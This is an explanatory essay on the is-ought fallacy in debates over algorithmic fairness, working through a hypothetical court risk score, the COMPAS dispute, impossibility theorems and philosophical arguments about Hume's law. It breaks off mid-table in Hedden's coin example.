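# The is-ought fallacy in fairness debates: rejecting statistically true estimates as unfair

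## Estimates, verdicts of fairness and the steps between them

Courts, banks, insurers and hospitals use statistics about many people to estimate what one person will do or suffer, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a borrower will repay a loan. The estimates often differ by race, sex or age, and people argue about whether that is fair. Their arguments mix descriptive claims about how things are, such as the share of a group that repays its loans, with normative claims about what is right or fair, or what ought to be done.

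David Hume observed in 1739 that no normative conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises, a thesis philosophers call Hume's law. Getting from facts to a verdict therefore requires a further premise that is itself normative. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, calls this a "normative bridge premise". Someone commits the is-ought fallacy when they draw a normative conclusion from descriptive premises without stating or defending a bridge premise. In fairness debates, the missing premise is easy to overlook because words like "accurate", "biased" and "unequal" already sound like verdicts.

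### Two groups and one score

Suppose a court wants to know which defendants will reoffend within two years. The defendants belong to two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. A statistical tool scores each person as "high", which means a 60% chance of reoffending, or "low", which means a 10% chance. The court releases everyone and, two years later, counts how many have reoffended.

| Score | A: reoffend | A: do not | A: total | B: reoffend | B: do not | B: total |
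|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (60%) | 360 | 240 | 600 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Low (10%) | 40 | 360 | 400 | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The outcome variable is what the tool's makers trained it to predict, in this case reoffending within two years. Real records mostly hold arrests rather than offences, but the example ignores the difference. The base rate is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, which is 40% in A (400 of 1,000) and 20% in B (200 of 1,000).

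The score is accurate for both groups in the sense that statisticians call calibration. In each group, the outcome occurs in 60% of the people with a score of 60% (360 of 600 in A and 120 of 200 in B). The low score of 10% is also accurate, with 40 of 400 in A and 80 of 800 in B. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, warn against reading such a score as a fact about one individual. The 60% describes the 600 people in A who share the score. The outcome will not occur for 240 of them, and the score cannot be used to identify which 240.

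Error rates group people by whether they reoffended. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend who have a high score, which is 240 of 600 (40%) in A and 80 of 800 (10%) in B. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who have a low score, which is 40 of 400 (10%) in A and 80 of 200 (40%) in B. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get a high score in A as in B, while reoffenders are four times as likely to get a low score in B as in A.

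Some reference works get these definitions wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness* counts false positives "out of the total number of people predicted to have the trait". In the table above, that gives 240 of 600 for A and 80 of 200 for B, which is 40% in both groups, so the inequality disappears. This quantity is called the false discovery rate, and the online notes *Parity Measures* list the two formulas side by side. *Classification* defines all the rates correctly in a table, but a later passage on credit scores calls the false negative rate the "false positive rate".

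A score can be equally well calibrated for both groups and still have very different false positive rates. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that the two measures count the same errors as shares of different totals. In A, the 240 people who have a high score but do not reoffend are 40% of those with a high score and 40% of those who do not reoffend. In B, the 80 such people are also 40% of those with a high score, but only 10% of those who do not reoffend, a much larger group than in A.

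With these two scores, the tool's makers could not have kept both scores calibrated and produced different false positive rates. If a share *s* of a group gets the high score and both scores are calibrated, the group's base rate must equal 0.6*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), which is 0.1 + 0.5*s*. So *s* must be 60% in A, where the base rate is 40%, and 20% in B, where it is 20%. The false positive rate is 0.4*s* divided by the share who do not reoffend, which gives 0.24/0.6 in A and 0.08/0.8 in B. A higher base rate raises the false positive rate because it increases the numerator and decreases the denominator.

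### From a probability to a decision

The 60% is an estimate, a probability or quantity that a person or a model assigns before anyone decides what to do with it. To act, the court needs a decision rule, which turns estimates into actions, such as "detain everyone with a high score". Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, models the two as separate functions. A predictive model takes in what the court knows about a person and outputs a probability. A decision function takes in that probability, and possibly the other information again, and outputs an action based on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Beigang thinks it is a category mistake to speak of a decision's accuracy or a prediction's expected utility.

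The law already allows the same estimate to lead to different verdicts. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a juror who is 75% confident that John punched Bill. The juror should vote to acquit in a criminal trial but find John liable in a civil suit over the same punch. The evidence and confidence are the same in both cases, but the verdicts differ because how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction differs.

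The same goes for the cut-off in the example. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended does harm, as does releasing someone who then reoffends, and the table doesn't show how bad one is relative to the other. If the court only wants to minimize expected harm, it should detain someone with a 60% risk only if a needless detention is less than one and a half times as bad as a mistaken release (0.4 times the first harm has to be smaller than 0.6 times the second). For someone with a 10% risk, a needless detention would have to be less than one ninth as bad. The rule "detain the high scores and nobody else" therefore suits a court that considers a needless detention between one ninth and one and a half times as bad as a mistaken release. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A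 court that applied a ratio of ten to one to detention would detain only people with a risk above about 91%, so it would release all 2,000 people.

### Four arguments from one table

People who look at a table like this one tend to argue in one of four ways:

1. The score is accurate, so using it is fair.
2. The results are unequal, so the score is unfair.
3. The result is unjust, so the score is false.
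4. The score is true, but the court should not use it this way.

Critics use "is-ought fallacy" loosely for all of these arguments. Strictly, the term applies only to arguments that infer fairness from accuracy, or unfairness from inequality, without offering a norm to support the inference.

The argument from accuracy has an everyday form. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that algorithms carry human assumptions and so can automate bias. A writer for the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, scoffed on Twitter at the idea that algorithms "driven by math" could be racist. Hellman sums up this thought as "math is just math". But a score's accuracy is how well it matches what people go on to do. Concluding that the score is fair also requires a norm, perhaps that a court ought to treat equally risky people alike. Sharad Goel, who studies risk scores, defends something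 close to this in a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He argues that it is often preferable, though not in every setting, to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available.

Adding the norm that equally risky people should be treated alike makes the argument valid, but the norm may support less than the speaker wanted. A court could satisfy it by releasing everybody or by detaining everybody. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for a more cautious premise, that calibration is the one statistical criterion that may be necessary for fairness. A critic can use that premise to show that a miscalibrated score is unfair, but not that a calibrated score is fair, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

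Anyone who argues from inequality has to say which inequality matters and why. In A, 60% of people get a high score, against 20% in B. The false positive rate is 40% in A and 10% in B, which disadvantages A if a high score leads to jail. The score also classifies fewer people correctly in A, 72% against 84%. But B has the higher false negative rate, so the tool does worse in B if the concern is reoffenders whom the court releases. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, complain that researchers who propose a fairness metric usually argue from its mathematical properties and rarely explain its underlying moral assumptions.

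An unequal false positive rate does not by itself make a decision unfair. Long describes a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall, where the organisers know only each person's stride length. Stride predicts height equally well for men and women, but more men are tall. In Long's made-up figures, the organisers wrongly flag 50% of the men who are short enough to go and 20% of the women who are, yet it is hard to see this as an injustice to men. Similarly, if a high score in the court's table led to a place in a job-training scheme instead of detention, the 240 people in A with mistaken high scores would get help they did not need, and the 80 reoffenders in B with low scores would have the grievance. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the original complaint must rest on something besides the numbers. One defensible candidate, which Long rejects, is the norm that people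 who will not reoffend ought to run the same risk of detention whichever group they belong to.

Most people who argue in these two ways probably have a norm in mind but leave it unstated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even scholars in the field often take something to be manifestly fair or unfair without spelling out what they understand fairness to be. The charge of fallacy is therefore weaker than it sounds, since people can answer it by stating their norm. The two sides probably also disagree about which norm to apply. In the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, the critics pointed to unequal error rates and the makers to equal predictive value, and they could both be right about the figures. Narayanan (2025) makes a more radical complaint in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of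 an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people once an institution uses it. If so, both sides are using the wrong facts as well as leaving out a premise.

Reasoning in the opposite direction, from "unjust" to "false", is what philosophers call the moralistic fallacy. Someone might argue that A has suffered decades of neglect, that it would be a further injustice if its members reoffended twice as often as B's, and that the 40% therefore cannot be right. But 400 of A's members did reoffend, whatever they deserve. A respectable argument is easily confused with this one. If the police watch A more closely than B, arrest records will overstate the difference between the groups, and a tool trained on those records will reproduce the error. This objection is descriptive, and evidence about policing can settle it.

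The word "biased" makes the confusion worse because it has two meanings, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it differs on average from the true value, while in many debates about algorithms the word refers to a disparity between groups that is objectionable for social reasons. The score in the example is not statistically biased in either group, but it may well be biased in the social sense. Someone who shifts from the social meaning to the statistical one turns a moral complaint into a claim of factual error without giving any evidence of an error.

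Someone can also accept the estimate and object to its use, as judges routinely do. The same textbook chapter notes that young defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are loath to give them longer sentences for it because they see the young as less culpable. The estimate is an undisputed premise of this argument, the norm is that a sentence should follow culpability, and the conclusion is about the decision rule. The blog post *Prediction and Fairness* argues similarly that charging somebody more because of their race seems wrong even if it makes for better predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman has proposed a more general norm that when past injustice has produced a difference between groups, anyone who acts on that difference has a moral reason not to carry the injustice further, though other reasons can outweigh it.

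None of this is a fallacy as long as the speaker states the norm. The norm may still be bad, or its consequences too harmful. Suppose a reformer persuades the court that past injustice caused A's higher base rate, and that the court should drop the score and release everyone. Compared with detaining everyone with a high score, this spares 320 people who would not have reoffended, but it also frees 480 who go on to reoffend. A reformer who objects only to the use of the score has to accept both figures.

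## Whether an "ought" can follow from an "is"

Anyone who accuses someone of the is-ought fallacy assumes Hume's law, which philosophers have disputed for decades. The law is also stronger than anything Hume plainly wrote. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he complains that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to statements that use "ought". Because "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume thinks these writers should explain how they deduced it from statements of an entirely different kind, a deduction that "seems altogether inconceivable".

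In *Hume on Is and Ought*, the philosopher Charles Pigden explains that Hume was arguing against the orthodoxy of his time, which held that people could prove moral truths from self-evident axioms. Hume believed he had already shown that no substantive moral claim is self-evident. Someone might still try to deduce moral claims from non-moral ones, and he wrote the paragraph on "is" and "ought" to rule this out. Pigden thinks Hume saw no need to argue the point because his readers already accepted that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that the premises lack.

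In the twentieth century, most readers took the paragraph to state a general thesis of logic, which R. M. Hare and others named Hume's law. Few passages in Hume have caused more disagreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. Some interpreters think he denied only that moral conclusions can be strictly proved, so facts could still make one probable. Others point out that Hume himself often argues from facts about what observers approve of to conclusions about virtue. The logical thesis can be assessed separately from the question of what Hume meant.

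### Hume's law and Moore's fallacy

Textbooks often equate Hume's law with the "naturalistic fallacy", a phrase G. E. Moore made famous in 1903. Pigden uses an example to distinguish them. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" seems valid, but its logical form doesn't make it valid, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. Adding the premise that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition, makes the first argument logically valid.

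Under Hume's law, logic alone cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a definition that links moral terms to factual ones. Moore further claimed that "good" cannot be defined in other terms, and that anyone who defines it that way commits a fallacy. This conflicts with Hume's own view, since he defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval.

The difference matters when people define fairness. A statistician may stipulate that "fair" means "calibrated in every group". The court's tool from the earlier example is then fair by definition, and the statistician has not broken Hume's law. But "the score is fair" now means only that it is calibrated, which does not tell a defendant whether the court ought to use it. To answer that, the statistician needs the norm that courts ought to use scores that are fair in this sense, and that norm is not true by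 definition.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior (1960), in *The Autonomy of Ethics*, attacked the law with counterexamples that need no definitions at all. Two of them work as a pair. The first has a single premise:

- Tea is a common drink in England.
- Therefore, tea is a common drink in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

An "or" sentence is true if either half is true, so the argument is valid. The second argument uses that sentence as a premise:

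- Tea is not a common drink in England.
- Tea is a common drink in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid too, because the first premise rules out one half of the "or" sentence and leaves the other. (The first premise is false, but a valid argument only has to be one whose conclusion would be true if its premises were.)

Anyone who sorts all sentences into descriptive and normative must decide where to put the "or" sentence. If it is normative, the first argument gets a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise. If it is descriptive, the second argument does. Either way, Hume's law as usually stated is false.

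Bridge premises can have the same structure as Prior's odd sentence. In standard logic, "if the score is calibrated, the court ought to use it" is equivalent to "the score is not calibrated or the court ought to use it". By Prior's first argument, this follows from the fact alone that the score is not calibrated. But someone who derived the bridge premise this way could not use it to conclude that the court ought to use the score, because they would also need the premise that the score is calibrated, which contradicts the fact they started from.

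Pigden argues that the "ought" in Prior's first conclusion is idle, because one can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", or any other phrase, and the argument stays valid. In the second argument, changing the phrase in the premise alone makes the argument invalid, so the premise was already a moral one. Pigden's amended law is that no "ought" follows from an "is" unless the "ought" is idle in this way. He thinks the same rule holds outside ethics, since no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention them, unless the mention of hedgehogs is idle.

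The repair works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog" rather than a logical word like "or". Logicians who study obligation usually treat it as a logical word, and in their systems some arguments do lead from a purely descriptive premise to a conclusion about what is permitted. Gerhard Schurz proved a version that allows for this. If "ought" appears only in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion says ought to happen can be replaced with something else and the argument stays valid. An argument that New Zealanders ought to be shot would work equally well as an argument that they ought to be pampered, so it could not support doing one thing rather than another.

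### Russell's barrier theorem

Schurz has to start from a list of normative words, but people are often arguing about which words belong on it. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the logician Gillian Russell avoids the list by asking whether a sentence's truth would change if the norms changed and the facts did not. Her 2023 book, *Barriers to Entailment*, develops the approach at length.

Russell's model contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some of the worlds are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* holds in every superb world. Shifting the norms means choosing a different set of superb worlds and changing nothing else. A sentence is normative if some shift could turn it from true to false, and a set of premises is descriptive if no shift could.

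The theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true under every shift. To prove it, suppose this condition fails. Then there is a case where the premises are true and some shift makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they remain true after the shift. The shifted case therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

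Prior's first argument falls under the exception, since the "or" sentence is true under any norms at all if tea-drinking is common. The second does not start from descriptive premises. Where tea-drinking is rare and New Zealanders ought to be shot, both premises are true, but a shift to kinder norms makes the "or" sentence false. (The exception also covers "ought implies can", the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible.)

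*Barriers to Consequence* (Restall and Russell, 2010) gives an earlier version that needed no exception, but it counted a sentence as normative only if, in every case where the sentence was true, a shift could make it false. Prior's "or" sentence was then neither descriptive nor normative, so the theorem did not apply to it. This gap is awkward because it leaves out conditional norms, including bridge premises like the one about calibration.

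The exception is harmless. A "shift" in Russell's sense can leave the norms unchanged, so the exception covers exactly the valid arguments from descriptive premises. Whatever follows from the facts alone must therefore hold under any norms, and cannot help anyone choose between them. For example, "the court ought to use the score" does not follow from "the score is calibrated". If every figure in the court's table stays the same but the norms shift from requiring courts to act on the best estimates to requiring them to release everyone, the premise stays true and the conclusion becomes false. More data about groups A and B would not make the inference valid.

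Hume's law, that no "ought" follows from an "is", doesn't show that complaints of unfairness are mere opinion, though people sometimes dismiss them on that basis. Russell's proof also yields barriers between claims about particular cases and claims about all cases, and between claims about the past and claims about the future. Pigden (2025) points out in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's book, that nobody infers from those barriers that claims about the future cannot be true or false. Moral claims may not be true or false, but the is-ought barrier gives no reason to think so.

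### Searle's promise

The best-known attempt to get an "ought" from an "is" relies on the meaning of a word. The philosopher John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, begins with something Jones says and ends with what Jones ought to do:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has taken on an obligation to pay.
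4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to make each step follow. To get from 1 to 2, he assumes facts such as that Jones speaks English, is serious and is not acting in a play. The step to 3 relies on his view that a promise is, by definition, an act of placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps hold "other things being equal", since an obligation can lapse or give way to a more urgent one. Searle insists that none of these premises is a moral principle.

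James and Judith Thomson objected that "other things being equal" hides an "ought", because knowing that other things are equal requires knowing that no weightier duty conflicts with paying. Searle's answer was to move the phrase into the conclusion. "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought", and Pigden, in a longer paper also titled *Hume on Is and Ought*, accepts that it would be a genuine moral conclusion if Searle could reach it.

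Hare's objection is stronger. Promising is an institution with rules, rather like a game, and someone can understand the rules without accepting that they bind anybody. Pigden gives the example of William Godwin, an English radical of the 1790s, who fully understood what a promise was but took the eccentric view that promising makes no difference to what one ought to do. He held that if a promised act is just, one ought to do it anyway, and if it is unjust, one ought not to do it.

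Duelling makes the point clearer because hardly anyone accepts its rules now. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring in "Popery". Wellington challenged him. Under the rules of duelling, Winchilsea ought then to have fought or apologised. He fired into the air and then apologised. If Searle's method worked, Winchilsea would have had a moral duty to fight or apologise simply because Wellington had issued a valid challenge. Plenty of people at the time thought duelling barbaric and would have denied that he had any such duty.

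Searle tried to block the comparison by arguing that all obligations require consent, which Winchilsea had not given. Pigden replies that people throughout history have believed they had duties to parents or princes that they never agreed to. They may have been wrong, but they did not misunderstand the word "obligation". So Searle's argument shows only that, according to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay. Concluding that Jones morally ought to pay requires the premise that people morally ought to do what those rules require. Sikora (1975) finds the gap earlier in the argument, agreeing that a promise creates an obligation but denying that purely factual grounds can establish that somebody has made a promise.

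Searle's argument is so persuasive because almost everybody accepts the premise he left out. Similar arguments about fairness rely on premises that fewer people accept. If a professional code defines a fair test as one with equal error rates, it follows that a member who gives a test with unequal error rates breaks the code. Whether the member also does wrong depends on whether the code is good.

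### When a missing premise is a fault

People often leave premises out of ordinary arguments. A doctor who says "this drug would kill you, so I won't prescribe it" has not stated that doctors ought not to kill their patients, but nobody would call this a fallacy. The court's risk score also relies on an unstated premise, though a factual one, that future defendants will behave much like past ones. Without that premise, no claim about the future follows from past records.

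Almost everything people say about what to do relies on an unstated norm, so relying on one should not by itself count as a fallacy. The charge is more useful when reserved for speakers who cannot supply a bridge premise they would be willing to defend, or who have hidden the premise in a word that looks descriptive.

Any argument can be made valid by adding a premise, so supplying a premise must mean more than that. Someone who argues that a tool is unfair because it flags more people in A than in B can add "if this tool flags more people in A than in B, it is unfair", but this only repeats the argument. A real bridge premise, such as "any tool that flags a larger share of one group than of another is unfair", also applies to other cases. The speaker must then call a breast cancer test unfair if it flags a larger share of women than of men. If they won't, they can look for a narrower norm,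 perhaps one about tools that lead to punishment. If they reject the consequences of every norm they try but still won't give up the verdict, the charge of fallacy is justified.

### Two senses of "bias"

Smuggling a premise is easiest with words that describe and evaluate at once, and "bias", with its statistical and moral senses, causes the most trouble. Statisticians write theirs as a formula:

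bias = expected estimate − true value

The expected estimate is the average that a method would give over many repeated samples. If 40% of a group reoffend and a method's estimates average 46% over many samples, its bias is six percentage points. A single estimate of 46% does not show that the method is biased, since an unbiased method can miss by that much by chance.

Statisticians sometimes prefer a biased method. A method's average squared error is its bias squared plus its variance, which measures how much its estimates scatter. Choosing a method with a bias of 2 and a variance of 9 over one with no bias and a variance of 25 lowers the average squared error from 25 to 13 and does not wrong anyone.

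*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) takes the moral sense of "bias" from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 used "bias of moral import" to mean unfair discrimination. On their account, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good on "grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Measurement alone cannot establish this, because calling grounds unreasonable or inappropriate is a value judgment.

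A procedure can be biased in the moral sense without estimating anything. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The boards had no true value to get wrong, but Stinson argues that these pupils were victims of racial discrimination.

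Arguments about algorithms often need "biased" to have both meanings:

- The tool is biased against group A.
- Courts ought not to use biased tools.
- Therefore, courts ought not to use this tool.

Suppose the tool's estimates for A run six points too high on average. The first premise is then true in the statistical sense of "biased", but the second is obvious only in the moral sense, where it means that courts ought not to discriminate unfairly. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. If "biased" is statistical in both premises, the second becomes much more doubtful, because it means that courts should never use a method whose estimates are off on average, even by a little and even if every alternative is worse. If it is moral in both, the speaker has to explain why a six-point overestimate is unfair. That may well be possible, since people in A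 could go to jail because of it, but the explanation would be the bridge premise that was hidden by the ambiguity of "biased".

Defenders of algorithms also exploit the ambiguity of the word "bias". Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, combine two claims that are common among AI researchers, that people are algorithms and that algorithms cannot be biased. Together these imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. The paper avoids this conclusion by specifying which kind of bias is meant. Every learning method has what computer scientists call inductive bias, the assumptions that let it generalise from examples. A method that fits only straight lines will miss a curve however much data it has. It is more plausible that a general learning method has no *social* bias before anyone trains it on data, but the systems that judge people have already been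 trained and may have acquired such bias.

### Descriptions that already evaluate

All of this assumes that people can separate the descriptive part of what they say from the evaluative part, which some philosophers doubt. In *Moral Arguments*, Philippa Foot (1958) discusses the word "rude". To call behaviour rude is to condemn it, but the word applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Foot argues that someone who grants that behaviour does this cannot then deny that it is rude. If she is right, an evaluation follows from facts. Hilary Putnam later argued more broadly that facts and values are entangled, so many descriptions have no purely factual part to extract.

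A critic can reply to Foot by treating "rude" as Hare treated promising. A heckler can agree that it was rude to interrupt a tyrant's speech and still deny that it was wrong. Foot's defenders can answer that nobody could learn which acts count as rude without seeing what people object to in them. If they are right, we cannot split a word like "rude" or "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate verdict.

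Fairness debates are full of such words, including "merit", "qualified" and "discriminate". Even "reoffend" depends on what legislators chose to make a crime, and someone had to choose to predict it. But once people agree on what counts as reoffending, anyone can check by counting that 400 of the 1,000 people in A reoffended. Foot and Putnam give a reason to look for norms inside descriptions as well as between premises, but they don't justify hiding those norms from someone who disputes them.

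### A test for a missing premise

The following steps work for any argument that something is fair or unfair:

1. Replace words like "biased", "accurate" and "discriminates" with what somebody measured or observed. If a word resists, treat it as part of the verdict and ask what norm it carries.
2. Imagine someone who accepts all the facts but has different norms. If they can reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves, the argument needs a bridge premise.
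3. State that premise as a general norm, no broader than the argument requires.
4. Apply the norm to another case with the same features. If the speaker rejects the result, they must revise the norm or give up the conclusion.

One complaint is that Toronto's alphabetical order was unfair because most of the pupils with Z surnames were Chinese-Canadian and their classes started two weeks late. Someone could accept those facts but think that delays are nobody's fault and therefore not unfair, so the complaint also depends on a norm. The norm "schools ought not to sort pupils in a way that separates ethnic groups" would support it, but is too broad because it would also rule out the seating at a university exam Stinson once supervised. The hall was for students at the end of the alphabet, and all but one of the roughly 80 students whose surnames began with Z were Asian. They had the same desks,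 lighting and paper as everyone else, and Stinson sees no unfairness in that. A narrower norm, that schools ought not to make one ethnic group wait longer for lessons because of an arbitrary rule, rules out the late classes but not the exam seating.

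## From group statistics to a verdict of fair or unfair

People used the same statistics to reach opposite conclusions about whether the COMPAS risk score was fair. The company Northpointe developed the score, and courts have used it in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer questions about matters such as past arrests, work, housing and friends, and the software gives each of them a score from 1 to 10. The questions do not cover race, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants.

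### The same records, two measures

The reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag, because Northpointe's own guide describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results:

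| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones, and among those who did, it failed to flag white defendants far more often. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rate was still higher for black defendants, at 16% compared with 5% for white defendants. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a score of 5 or more. COMPAS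 does not use race, so that remaining gap presumably comes from other answers on the questionnaire. Whether those answers are fair grounds for a score is a separate question.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, which now trades as equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its defence relied on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people in whom the outcome occurs. The last row of the table shows that PPV is about the same for both races. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp added that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

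The two sides also disagreed about samples and methods, but ProPublica had published both sets of figures itself. Among flagged defendants, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, which ProPublica cited as evidence that the score predicted about equally well for both races. Among the rest, the rates were 35% and 29%. Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label, so purely as an estimate of who would be arrested again, the label slightly understated black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

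Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files. This inflates the base rates and the PPV but leaves the error rates roughly unchanged, because each error rate is calculated among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the two sides' measures. Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, so that *pN* of them reoffend. The tool flags all of these except the share it misses, which gives (1 − FNR) × *pN* correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of mistaken flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people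 who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the court example, 60% of high scorers in each group reoffend, so the middle factor is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 for both. Group A has a base rate of 40%, and 90% of its reoffenders have high scores, so its false positive rate is 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 40%. Group B has a base rate of 20%, and 60% of its reoffenders have high scores, so its false positive rate is 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10%. Both match the rates counted from the table.

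If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The base rates in Broward County were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27% by Chouldechova's formula, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Northpointe could not have closed that gap without making one of the other two measures unequal.

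Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of values. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People in whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in each group.
- People in whom it does not occur have the same average score in each group.

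A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let *y* be the average score of a group's reoffenders and *x* the average score of everyone else in the group. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same *p*, unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. In the court's example, *x* is 0.30 in A and 0.15 in B, while *y* is 0.55 in A and 0.40 in B.

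The proof applies to judges as well as software. Requiring only approximate equality does not help much, because meeting all three conditions approximately still requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. But the result depends on the exact conditions. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define a weaker condition related to calibration, called Spanning, and show that it can be met alongside the two conditions on average scores in ordinary cases.

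### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are purely descriptive. They would also hold for smoke alarms in two kinds of kitchen. Someone who cares only about error rates and someone who cares only about calibration can both accept the proofs, so the proofs don't establish which measure to prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

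Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, quotes other scholars who nonetheless conclude from the theorems that no program can be unbiased or that race neutrality is unattainable. These conclusions follow only if fairness requires meeting all the incompatible measures at once. Someone who thinks it requires just one of them can accept the same proof and conclude that the others were never requirements. If "ought" implies "can", the theorems do rule out a norm that courts must always meet every measure, but they don't show which measure to give up.

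ProPublica's argument therefore needs a bridge premise, perhaps that a court ought not to use a risk score if, among people who will not reoffend, it flags a larger share of one race than of another. Northpointe's argument needs a different one, perhaps that a risk score is fair to two races if the people it flags in each are equally likely to reoffend.

ProPublica's premise is attractive because mistaken flags harm people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone who is flagged and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the racial difference in average penalty then equals the difference in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. If that gap is one year, COMPAS's error rates imply that black defendants in this group serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants.

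The premise looks less attractive when a court tries to satisfy it. In the example, the court could equalise the error rates by randomly releasing about 138 of the 600 high scorers in A and randomly detaining about 185 of the 800 low scorers in B. Both error rates would then be 31% in both groups. But the court would have detained about 166 more people in B who would not have reoffended, knowing that each of them had only a 10% risk. Defenders of equal error rates can reply that the court should collect better information or release more people instead. They may well be right, but they need a further norm to support this, since random selection satisfies the premise equally well.

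### A fair predictor with unequal error rates

Like Long, Hedden argues that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines that each person receives a weighted coin at random, with a label stating its chance of landing heads, and is then sent to one of two rooms, also at random. A predictor has to guess how each coin will land. It reads the label, uses that number as its score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It pays no attention to rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

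| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
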